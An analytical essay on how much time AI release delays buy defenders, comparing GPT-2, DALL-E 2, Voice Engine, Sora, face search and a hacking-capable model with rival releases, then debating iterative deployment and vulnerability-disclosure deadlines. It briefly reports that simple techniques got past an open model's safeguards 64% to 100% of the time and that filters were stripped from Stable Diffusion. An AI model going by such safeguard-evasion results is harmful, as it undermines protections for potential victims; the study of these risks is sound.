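Anthropic and OpenAI can't know when someone else will find the encryption weaknesses they are keeping secret. Earlier cases are easier to judge because the rival products have release dates. Others offered products comparable to GPT-2, the image generator DALL-E 2 and Sora within three to six months of OpenAI announcing each one, and before OpenAI had fully released its own model. Other companies were selling voice cloning more than a year before OpenAI publicly warned about it.

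### Students with borrowed computers

*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes the first full-size attempt to copy GPT-2, by Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He had never before worked with this type of model or with Google's specialised AI chips, which Google lent him free through a research programme. The project took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019, and cost him €600 to €800.

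Leahy put a model online that was slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 then available. He promised to publish his full-size copy on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went ahead in August. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again donated. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the students collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed Wikipedia articles, near-duplicates and very short documents.

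They adapted their program from the code of Grover, a fake news generator and detector, and hardly changed its settings. Grover's largest version was the same size as the full GPT-2 and had cost about $25,000 to train. Although Grover was meant as a defence against fake news, its code helped to shorten the window.

To judge the quality of their copy, the students used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word pieces, it is

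perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely options. OpenGPT-2 scored about the same as GPT-2 on most of the test collections. This is good evidence that it had learned as much about language, but the students didn't repeat Cornell's experiments, so they didn't show that readers would find its news stories equally credible.

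The copy came out about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and less than three months before OpenAI released the full model. If Leahy, an undergraduate, had kept to his plan, and his model was as good as he hoped, the window would have closed seven weeks earlier. His change of mind may therefore account for more than a quarter of the time OpenAI gained.

The students' dataset also helped the defence. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) names RoBERTa among the models that relied on it, and OpenAI built its November 2019 detector on RoBERTa. Copying has since become far cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reported that anyone could by then train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for that price.

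### Voices, pictures and video

In 2017 the Montreal start-up Lyrebird let people make a rough digital copy of their own voice from about a minute of speech. Two years later Corentin Jemine, a master's student in Belgium, published free software that imitated a voice from five seconds of audio, using a method that Google researchers had described in 2018. The imitations sounded robotic. Tortoise, a program that programmers could download from the spring of 2022, sounded much more natural but was slow to produce each sentence.

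ElevenLabs opened its service in January 2023, and within days people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities. Someone with no technical skill could now make a convincing clone, as the test at Lloyds soon confirmed. That September, Coqui published XTTS, a downloadable model that could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, less than the 15 Voice Engine needed. Coqui closed a few months later, but people could keep using the copies they had downloaded. So banks already faced both a paid service and a free model when OpenAI issued its warning.

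OpenAI had more of a lead in images. It announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and admitted people gradually from a waiting list. The rival service Midjourney opened to the public on 12 July, and on 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from its list. On 22 August Stability AI published Stable Diffusion as a file that anyone could download, and users could remove its filter for sexual images by changing a little code. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September.

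Stable Diffusion used part of CLIP, a model OpenAI had made public, to interpret users' descriptions. A developer can therefore hold back a finished product and still supply part of a competing one.

After OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, rivals took about four months to release similar video generators. Runway and others already sold generators, but their clips were short and often incoherent. In June the Chinese company Kuaishou introduced Kling, at first for users in China, and the American start-up Luma opened Dream Machine to everyone. Runway followed with a much better model at the start of July. On 3 December, six days before OpenAI released Sora, Tencent published HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model.

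OpenAI's demonstration may have sped up some of this. Kuaishou built Kling on a diffusion transformer, the design that OpenAI had described in February. The research behind the design had been public since 2022, but OpenAI had shown competitors that it was worth a large investment.

The table compares these cases with Claude Mythos Preview. Assuming each developer could have released its model on the day of the announcement, the time added runs from that day until the developer's own release or the first comparable rival, whichever came first.

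| Model | Developer's public warning | Developer's release | First comparable rival | Time added | Time added, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full size) | February 2019 | November 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Up to 9 months |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022 | 3 months | 4½ months |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | Eligible customers only | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None | None |
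| Sora | February 2024 | December 2024 | Dream Machine, June 2024 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | June 2026, in Fable 5 with safeguards | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 16 days | 2 months |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 162 on a scale for hacking ability described in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. Britain's AISI named both models when it described some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still refuse requests and ban users, but defenders could not assume that Anthropic alone controlled when such abilities reached customers.

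### What counts as comparable?

By the main standard in the table, a window ends when an ordinary user can use a rival's model to do roughly what the developer had warned about, even if the output is shorter or somewhat worse. The stricter standard requires the rival to match whatever made the withheld model stand out. DALL-E 2 stood out for realistic pictures, which Stable Diffusion produced better than Midjourney's early, painterly versions did. Mythos Preview stood out for the last three points on the hacking scale. A rival that lacked those points did not end the window, which lasted until Fable 5.

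Sora's result changes most. OpenAI had shown videos lasting up to a minute, while Dream Machine made clips of about five seconds. No rival in the table's sense had closed that gap by December, so a strict standard would count the whole ten months. But the version OpenAI released in December was limited to 20 seconds, so by the same standard OpenAI hadn't yet released what it had shown either. The February version may also have been too slow or expensive to sell, in which case part of the delay was ordinary product development, and holding Sora back added less time than the table suggests.

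The looser standard is generally better for people preparing for misuse. Someone faking a politician's remark or an explosion needs only a few convincing seconds, and a fraudster calling a bank needs only a cloned voice that passes the bank's check. The strict standard is more useful when the danger begins only at a certain level of capability, for example if only the strongest model can complete an attack without expert help.

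The dates also depend on which version of a capability is counted. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, but Google had been selling Veo 3, which also made realistic clips with speech, to American subscribers since May. Platforms that expected to have until OpenAI's next release to prepare had four months less than they thought.

### The face search that Google and Facebook held back

Face recognition had a much longer window. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a tool to identify people from photographs but had withheld it because people might misuse it. Facebook suggested the names of friends in users' photographs but did not let users look up strangers. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times later reported that Facebook engineers had gone further in private. In 2017 one of them wore a baseball cap fitted with a phone that announced the names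 of people he looked at.

Both companies also bought businesses that might have sold such a tool. Google bought the face recognition firm PittPatt in 2011. Facebook bought Face.com in 2012 and closed the service that let outside programmers use its technology. The purchases probably delayed the first public product, although the companies may simply have wanted the technology for themselves.

Anyone following the subject had a credible warning by the summer of 2011. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University photographed student volunteers on campus, compared the photos with Facebook profile pictures using the facial recognition software PittPatt, and identified about a third of the students. But neither Google nor Facebook accompanied its restraint with a programme for legislators or the public, which OpenAI did when it previewed Voice Engine.

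The window closed in February 2016, at least for people whose pictures were on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, when the Russian app FindFace made it possible to identify them from a photograph. Within months, harassers were using it to expose women who had appeared in pornography. In 2017, two Polish programmers started PimEyes, a search engine that uses a photograph of a face to find other web pages where the person appears. Clearview AI, founded the same year, sold a more powerful service to the police. By January 2020, when Hill revealed the extent of its business, Clearview had copied more than three billion pictures from the web, and over 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service.

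The window therefore lasted about five years in Russia and six elsewhere, longer than any of the delays in the table. The safeguards in place by 2017 were patchy:

- Illinois had required companies since 2008 to get consent before collecting face patterns and allowed individuals to sue. Texas passed a weaker law in 2009, and Washington state followed in 2017.
- The FTC held a workshop in December 2011. The following year it advised companies not to identify strangers to one another without consent, but the advice wasn't binding.
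- An American government attempt to agree a code of conduct lost its privacy groups in 2015. They walked out because industry wouldn't accept a rule of prior consent even for identifying a stranger on the street.
- The European Union adopted stronger rules on biometric data in 2016, as part of a general reform of privacy law that it had proposed in 2012. They took effect in 2018.

The Illinois law proved the most useful. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature, and Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States. But Illinois passed the law nearly three years before Schmidt spoke, so Google's decision could not have prompted it. Europe's privacy reform covered far more than face recognition. Google's decision more plausibly prompted the FTC workshop, which came only months after Schmidt's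 remarks, but Facebook's tagging feature and the Carnegie Mellon experiment had also drawn attention to the problem by then.

There is little sign that anyone used the companies' restraint to prepare, though it did benefit people by sparing them several years of easy face searches. The companies also missed an obvious precaution. Clearview built its database partly from pictures that people had posted on Facebook and other large sites, but Facebook, Google and others demanded that it stop copying their pictures only after the newspaper report in 2020.

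### Measuring the lag in 2026

Researchers measure how far open-weight language models lag behind closed ones by finding when closed models first reached the best open model's current scores.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For an open model with score *s*, he looked up *t*(*s*), the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least *s*. The lag on any later date *T* is

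lag = *T* − *t*(*s*).

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

The 93-day figure mostly measures the wait for the next open release, since it grows by one each day until somebody publishes a better open model. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. That is closer to the length of a window, because it measures how long Fable 5.1's general level had been available before anyone could download an equally capable model.

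Ergo's 177-day lag needs similarly careful interpretation. Kimi also scores higher than Fable 5, so people could download a model at Fable 5's level by 4 November, at most 148 days after Fable 5's release. The longer lag measures how far behind American companies are, but someone intending misuse can pick a Chinese model.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in hacking skills in October. The research group Epoch AI, where he works, combines tests that different models have taken by estimating an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test. In the group's general index, the expected score is

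score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model that does well on a hard test therefore gets a higher rating than one with the same score on an easy test. The version for hacking draws on about fifteen tests, most of them about building working attacks, according to Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*.

The best open-weight model on that scale was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart estimate a gap of six to seven months because that score falls between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi's weights, so it doesn't show that the hacking gap was still that wide in December.

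### From a lag to a window

A figure of three or seven months is an unreliable deadline for a bank or software company to plan around, for several reasons.

Closed models improve for some time before their public release. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true technical lag would then be longer, but outsiders gain time only if the laboratory warns them. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, which most of the world learned of two months before getting access to Fable 5.

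The estimated window also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the public tests probably understate the lag. A defender who relied on the private tests would expect almost twice as much time to prepare.

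Rankings can differ even between indexes from the same testing company. Raschka's index put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1, but Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model beat Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the company's main index, where only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* argues that no fixed set of tests can track the gap for years, because what counts as the frontier keeps changing.

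The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months for the first part of 2026, but lists seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking exercises and by almost seven on simulated attacks against a whole network. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave the longer figure less weight because it had fewer simulations, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them.

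None of these indexes covers voice cloning or video, so a platform can't use the lag for language models to estimate when convincing fake footage will become free.

The trend is also hard to read. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Open models have clearly come closer since then, but the ones Raschka measured were 64 to 175 days behind at release, with no steady movement in either direction. A planner could reasonably assume a window of two months in the bad case and six in the good one.

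Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but running them takes expensive servers, although a criminal can rent these. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. These small models catch up later than the large ones, and that later date matters for misuse that depends on many people having cheap, private access.

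Closed rival models end the window earlier for some purposes, as GPT-5.5 did, but their developers keep some control over them. Özcan and colleagues point out that once weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can train away the safeguards. The deadline for preparing for the most dangerous requests may therefore be the release of the first capable open-weight model.

### When did Mythos Preview's abilities become free?

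In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made it pointless to discuss restricting such abilities. He was a few months early, since AISI's tests found that the best open model that month only matched closed models from February or before. AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

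Others came close by September. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models. Epoch AI's score for GLM-5.3 was five points below that of Mythos Preview, but only two points below that of GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability had helped to prompt international warnings.

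Defenders had less than six months after Anthropic's announcement before attackers could download a model with similar abilities. That was almost three times the 63 days before Fable 5, and enough time for the industry's usual 90-day repair period if the maintainer heard about the flaw by the end of June. Even so, most of the flaws that Anthropic reported still had no known repair in November.

Z.ai extended the window by about two weeks. It offered GLM-5.3 through its own service first and delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks might be enough to install existing fixes, but not to work through a backlog.

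In October, Epoch AI tested the free model GLM-5.3 against Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, had made good use of its access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so outsiders can see a security fix in the code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. For these flaws, the time that mattered was the delay between writing a fix and delivering it, which Mozilla could shorten itself.

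## Does society adapt better through delay or through early exposure?

If society can count on only two to six months before someone else offers the same capability, a developer might do better to release early and let people learn by using it. OpenAI calls frequent public releases of gradually stronger systems "iterative deployment" and treats this as its normal policy, with exceptions such as Voice Engine.

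### Small shocks and large ones

OpenAI made the case for early exposure in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. The post was about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that people and institutions need to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks before they can adapt the economy and write sensible rules. It said planning without that experience is hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Releasing weaker systems first would also let society make its mistakes "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's quick corrections after launching Sora 2 fit this argument, although the company knew about the copyright problem before the launch.

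Whether several small shocks do less harm than one large one depends on what people do between them. Suppose AI improves by one unit a year for four years, and each year's damage is the square of the gap between what public models can do and what people are prepared for, so that a large gap does disproportionate harm. The table compares yearly releases with a single release in year four, assuming that competitors release nothing.

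| Release | How people respond | Gap in each year | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | They catch up before the next model | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Every year | They don't adapt | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 30 |
| Year four only | They ignore the warnings | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 16 |
| Year four only | The warnings get them halfway ready | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4 |

With these invented numbers, early release does much less damage than a delay whose warning is ignored, but only if people catch up with each model before the next one arrives. If they don't, yearly releases do almost twice as much damage as one late release, because the earlier models cause harm too. If warnings alone get people halfway ready, delay does as well as early release at its best. The argument therefore depends on how much faster people prepare for something they can use than for something they have only heard about.

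### What GPT-2 was an example of

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* linked iterative deployment to a change in how the company expected AGI to arrive. OpenAI had once expected a sudden jump, in which case a developer could only practice for it by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI said this was why it had first withheld GPT-2. By then it saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

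Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and helped plan GPT-2's release, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He also denied that a belief in sudden jumps had influenced the decision.

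Brundage is right that the release was gradual, and Shevlane described it the same way. OpenAI's account still has some basis, because a senior employee had told Shevlane that the company withheld the model partly as a symbol. That sounds like a rehearsal, but a developer can rehearse for stronger systems without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

His larger concern was the burden of proof. He feared that if OpenAI remembered GPT-2 as a case of excessive caution, anyone worried about a later model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, or the company would "just keep shipping".

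The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepted iterative deployment for now, as long as developers also use it to work out when to stop. He pointed out that OpenAI's critics in 2019 had wanted the whole model published at once, when nobody knew what would happen. Very little did happen, but he thought it made sense to find that out while OpenAI could still turn back.

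Mowshowitz also distinguished closed releases, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers, from open ones. A developer can release closed models more boldly because it has better options if something goes wrong. ChatGPT was a closed release. Every step of GPT-2's supposedly overcautious release was open and permanent, which made it the riskier kind by this measure.

### The case against learning by exposure

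Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's models would stay that similar. The forum post *Staged release* agrees that there is little need to phase in small steps, and adds that most releases when it was written barely advanced the frontier. It predicts that caution will matter more once a modest improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible. Mythos Preview may have been a step of that kind, since Mozilla's results with an earlier Claude model would not have been a good predictor of what Mythos Preview could find.

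Early release also gives attackers and defenders access on the same day, and Toner pointed out that attackers are often quicker to start using a new model.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". People choose to use ChatGPT, but AI tools can also harm people who may never have opened an account with an AI company, such as a student whose classmate makes a fake nude of her or someone whose father wires money to a cloned voice. Developers learn from such cases and improve their filters, but too late for the people already hurt.

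Developers cannot undo every mistake. For example, they could not recall Sora videos that people had already saved. A release may also leave less time to prepare for the next one. Mowshowitz described ChatGPT as a starting gun that set off a large increase in spending on AI. If he is right, its release taught the public about chatbots but also brought stronger models sooner.

### Relying on neither

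Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the effort elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles earlier general technologies such as electricity, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from. They sort the possible measures into four groups:

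- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the knowledge that defences depend on, through research funding, openness from developers and technical staff in government
- preparing for particular harms, with early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI
- spreading AI widely, through competition and open models

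Narayanan and Kapoor think people who disagree about almost everything else could support the first three groups. The fourth group helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

They object to relying on restricted access because it can fail all at once. A leaked model or a cheaper training method would expose people to something they had counted on a company to withhold. If many products depend on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows.

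In a 2026 follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that restriction gains a few months at most. They didn't oppose using those months, and thought testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they were wary of "extraordinary" government powers, meaning those that act on harms nobody has demonstrated, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass the usual democratic process. Their historical example is encryption software. The American government once restricted its export for fear of helping criminals, but later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

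They also pointed to fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding code large amounts of unusual input. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at this, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders know their own systems. Mythos Preview complicates the comparison, since it found flaws far faster than volunteer maintainers could repair them. That problem arguably strengthens the case for resilience, because the maintainers lacked money and staff.

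The view has two weak points. First, it depends on governments doing ordinary work well, such as passing budgets and getting agencies to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American record on this underwhelming, and suggest that emergency powers look attractive partly because only the president has to act. Second, it relies on a comparison with past technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way, though it says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions could still be correct.

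OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) compares AI resilience to the seat belts and other systems that made cars broadly beneficial. The comparison is less reassuring than OpenAI intended, because American law didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T.

### What schools did about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without giving schools time to prepare, and students could immediately use it to write essays. Education is therefore a good test of whether society adapts through early exposure. The harm was obvious to teachers, and schools could set their own rules.

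Schools were slow to set rules for AI tools. In May 2023, UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities worldwide and found that fewer than 10% had formal guidance on these tools, according to UN News' *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms*. American school districts gave priority to helping staff use AI. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) found that 60% of districts planned to have trained teachers to use AI by the summer of 2024. In interviews, district leaders said they had put less effort into rules for students, mainly because they saw AI as a way to make teachers' jobs easier.

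State governments took even longer to set requirements for schools. Ohio passed a law in August 2025 requiring every school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Even so, Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) reports that Ohio was the first state to set such a deadline.

By the spring of 2026, most American public school teachers had received no formal guidance on their own use of AI. Malek Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, reported that 18% had received formal guidance, 48% had only informal guidance such as a conversation, and 34% had none. Rules for students were somewhat more common. In Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers, 33% said their school had a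 formal policy on student use.

Students did not wait for district policies before using AI. The research organisation RAND found that the share of American high school students using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% between May and December 2025, according to K-12 Dive. Where districts did have policies, they often left the decision to teachers. EdSurge's *The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* classified 44% of the policies it examined as allowing students to use AI only with their teacher's permission.

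Universities changed more. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates in December 2025, and 65% said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. By then 94% were using AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The share who had put AI-written text straight into an assignment rose from 3% to 12% over the same period. Students were still unsure what their universities wanted. About as many said their institution encouraged them to use AI as said it didn't, and some worried about being falsely accused of cheating.

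Formal rules remained uncommon worldwide, even in universities. A 2025 UNESCO survey found that 19% had a formal AI policy, according to Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*. EdCentral's *UNESCO survey* reports nearly two-thirds, but that figure includes institutions still developing their guidance and covers only members of UNESCO's academic networks.

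ChatGPT became available to all American schools on the same day, but richer schools prepared sooner. RAND found that 25% of principals in the wealthiest schools reported having guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year, compared with 13% in the poorest. Education Week (2025) reported that RAND had used districts' own plans to project that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained their teachers by the autumn of 2025, compared with only six in ten high-poverty districts.

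### Did the changes work?

Nobody really knows whether society adapts better through delay or through early exposure. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, published by Stanford University, describes a review of more than 800 papers that found only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect. None of these tested a tool for students in American schools. Most measured people's short-term performance on a task, and few looked at what they remembered or could do later.

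That gap matters because good work done with AI is weak evidence of learning. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026* summarises studies in which students with general-purpose AI tools produced better work, but the advantage tended to disappear or reverse once they lost access. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) raises the same concern, based on a national survey of American teenagers, who often used AI in their classwork without guardrails. Students also worry about this, but RAND's Heather Schwartz told Education Week that their belief that AI harms their thinking doesn't prove that it does.

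Teachers most often responded by relying more on older methods. In the Ipsos poll, 39% said they were setting more handwritten work, and 39% said they were setting more work in class. A supervised, handwritten essay shows what a student can write without a chatbot, but it takes up lesson time and doesn't address chatbot use on homework, where students are supposed to practise. Despite such changes, 57% of teachers said AI was making it harder to judge what students know.

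This record supports a weak form of the exposure argument. GPT-2 showed in 2019 that a computer could write passable prose, but there is little sign that schools prepared during the next three and a half years. After ChatGPT was released, universities rewrote assessments and many teachers changed the work they assigned. Educators seem to respond more to a tool their students are using than to a warning about one.

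The record in education doesn't support the stronger claim that institutions catch up before the next model arrives. Developers replaced their models many times while schools were writing their first policies, so much of education looked more like the table's second row than its first. The record also can't show whether schools would have done better with, say, a year of teacher-only access, because nobody tried that. And learning slowly, as schools did, may be riskier elsewhere. A teacher who fails to spot a machine-written essay can set a test next month, but a hospital may not recover so easily from an attack on its computers.

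### What waiting costs

The most direct harm of a delay is that it keeps people from doing good with the tool. Voice Engine's early partners used it to restore speech to people who had lost it, but others with the same condition couldn't get it. Many of them could have used ElevenLabs instead, which limits the loss. A rival product reduces both the harm a delay does and the protection it provides, so a delay that achieves little may also do the public little harm, though the developer still loses sales.

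A limited release also favours the organisations that get access. Project Glasswing's partners could repair their products with a model their smaller competitors couldn't buy, so large suppliers gained a commercial advantage from a safety measure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect lasting restrictions to concentrate the market further.

Independent researchers are also worse off when only a few companies can build or examine the best models. They can't study those models closely, so they and other outsiders have to take the companies' word about how dangerous the models are. People were already making this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019.

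When a developer warns of harm and none occurs, its next warning may also be less believable. Suppose a bank thinks a developer is equally likely to be a good judge of danger, whose warnings come true 60% of the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings come true 5% of the time. If the first warning comes to nothing, the bank should lower its confidence that the developer is a good judge from 50% to about 30% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95)). If a second warning also comes to nothing, the bank should lower it to about 15%.

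That calculation is unfair to a developer whose delay worked, because a prevented harm looks to the bank like a false alarm. Nobody seems to have measured how much trust such warnings have lost. But by 2025 OpenAI was presenting GPT-2 as a case of unusual caution, which probably made later warnings harder to take seriously.

### Evidence and fairness

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by comparing how quickly institutions respond to warnings, limited trials and public releases, and by measuring whether capabilities improve smoothly and whether new models help attackers more than defenders. The answers will probably differ between tools that write essays, imitate voices or find software flaws, so a single release policy may not suit them all. OpenAI seems to accept this. In a 2023 post, it said it would change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, and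 in a 2025 statement it allowed for limiting some models to trusted users.

Other disagreements would remain no matter how much evidence we had. For example, everyone might agree that releasing a voice-cloning tool this year would let 10,000 people speak in their own voices again, and that fraudsters would use it to steal the savings of 100 others. Some people would release it because far more would gain than lose. Others would refuse because the 100 never agreed to the risk and may not recover from the loss, although the 10,000 never agreed to wait either.

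Narayanan and Kapoor also ask whether a government may legitimately restrict what people build because of a danger that reasonable people doubt. They think it generally shouldn't, and they prefer policies that people with very different values can accept. A company that withholds its own product doesn't raise quite the same problem, since nobody is forcing it to wait. But it still decides, without a vote, which people outside the company will bear the risk and which will go without the benefit.

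## What makes a period of delay get used?

Years before AI developers began to delay releases, security researchers were giving software companies deadlines to fix flaws. Their records cover thousands of repairs, so they are better evidence than the handful of AI cases of what gets people to act in a limited time.

### Ninety days to fix it

Under coordinated disclosure, a private warning goes to the party that can fix the problem. It identifies the exact fault and gives a publication date. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, includes the date in its first report. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the team publishes the details after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if the company releases one within the 90 days. A company can get an extension if it commits to releasing a fix within another 14 days.

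Google's security researchers used to let each company choose when a flaw would be made public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Google's Project Zero team later set a 90-day deadline, with a possible 14-day extension. Between February 2015 and July 2025, companies and open-source projects fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 before users had a fix.

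Schoen (2022), a member of the team, examined 376 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021. Fixes took 61 days on average, falling from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Linux programmers averaged 25 days and Oracle averaged 109, though Oracle's figure is based on only seven flaws. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which can afford many programmers.

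These figures don't show how many fixes the deadline caused, because every flaw had a deadline. Schoen suspected that companies treated Project Zero's reports as special because the team has a good reputation and publishes when the deadline passes. The team understands that some companies put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

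Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) had a better comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, because some of the flaws in their data became public before a patch existed and others did not. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

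Such estimates are fragile, partly because flaws aren't made public at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed data from this research for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors fixed publicly known flaws more slowly than private ones, probably because people tend to keep the most serious flaws private and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog post concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to fix, or 63% in a revised model. Neither model fits the data well, and even the direction of the effect is doubtful. The post used Cox regression, which estimates how likely a patch is to arrive at any given moment, so the positive coefficient behind the 35% figure would normally mean a faster fix, not a slower one.

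The quality of a fix matters as well as its speed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models an official who chooses how long a vendor's "protected period" should last, knowing that the choice affects both. Publishing the flaw at once may hurry the vendor, but it leaves users exposed until the patch is ready.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A software flaw usually has an owner who can write one repair for everybody, but that repair can take time to reach users. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has a fix ready but the companies that use its component haven't yet put it into their products. Delivery can be slow within a single company too. In Schoen's figures, a public fix for WebKit, the engine of Apple's browser, took 12 days on average to write and another 61 to reach users.

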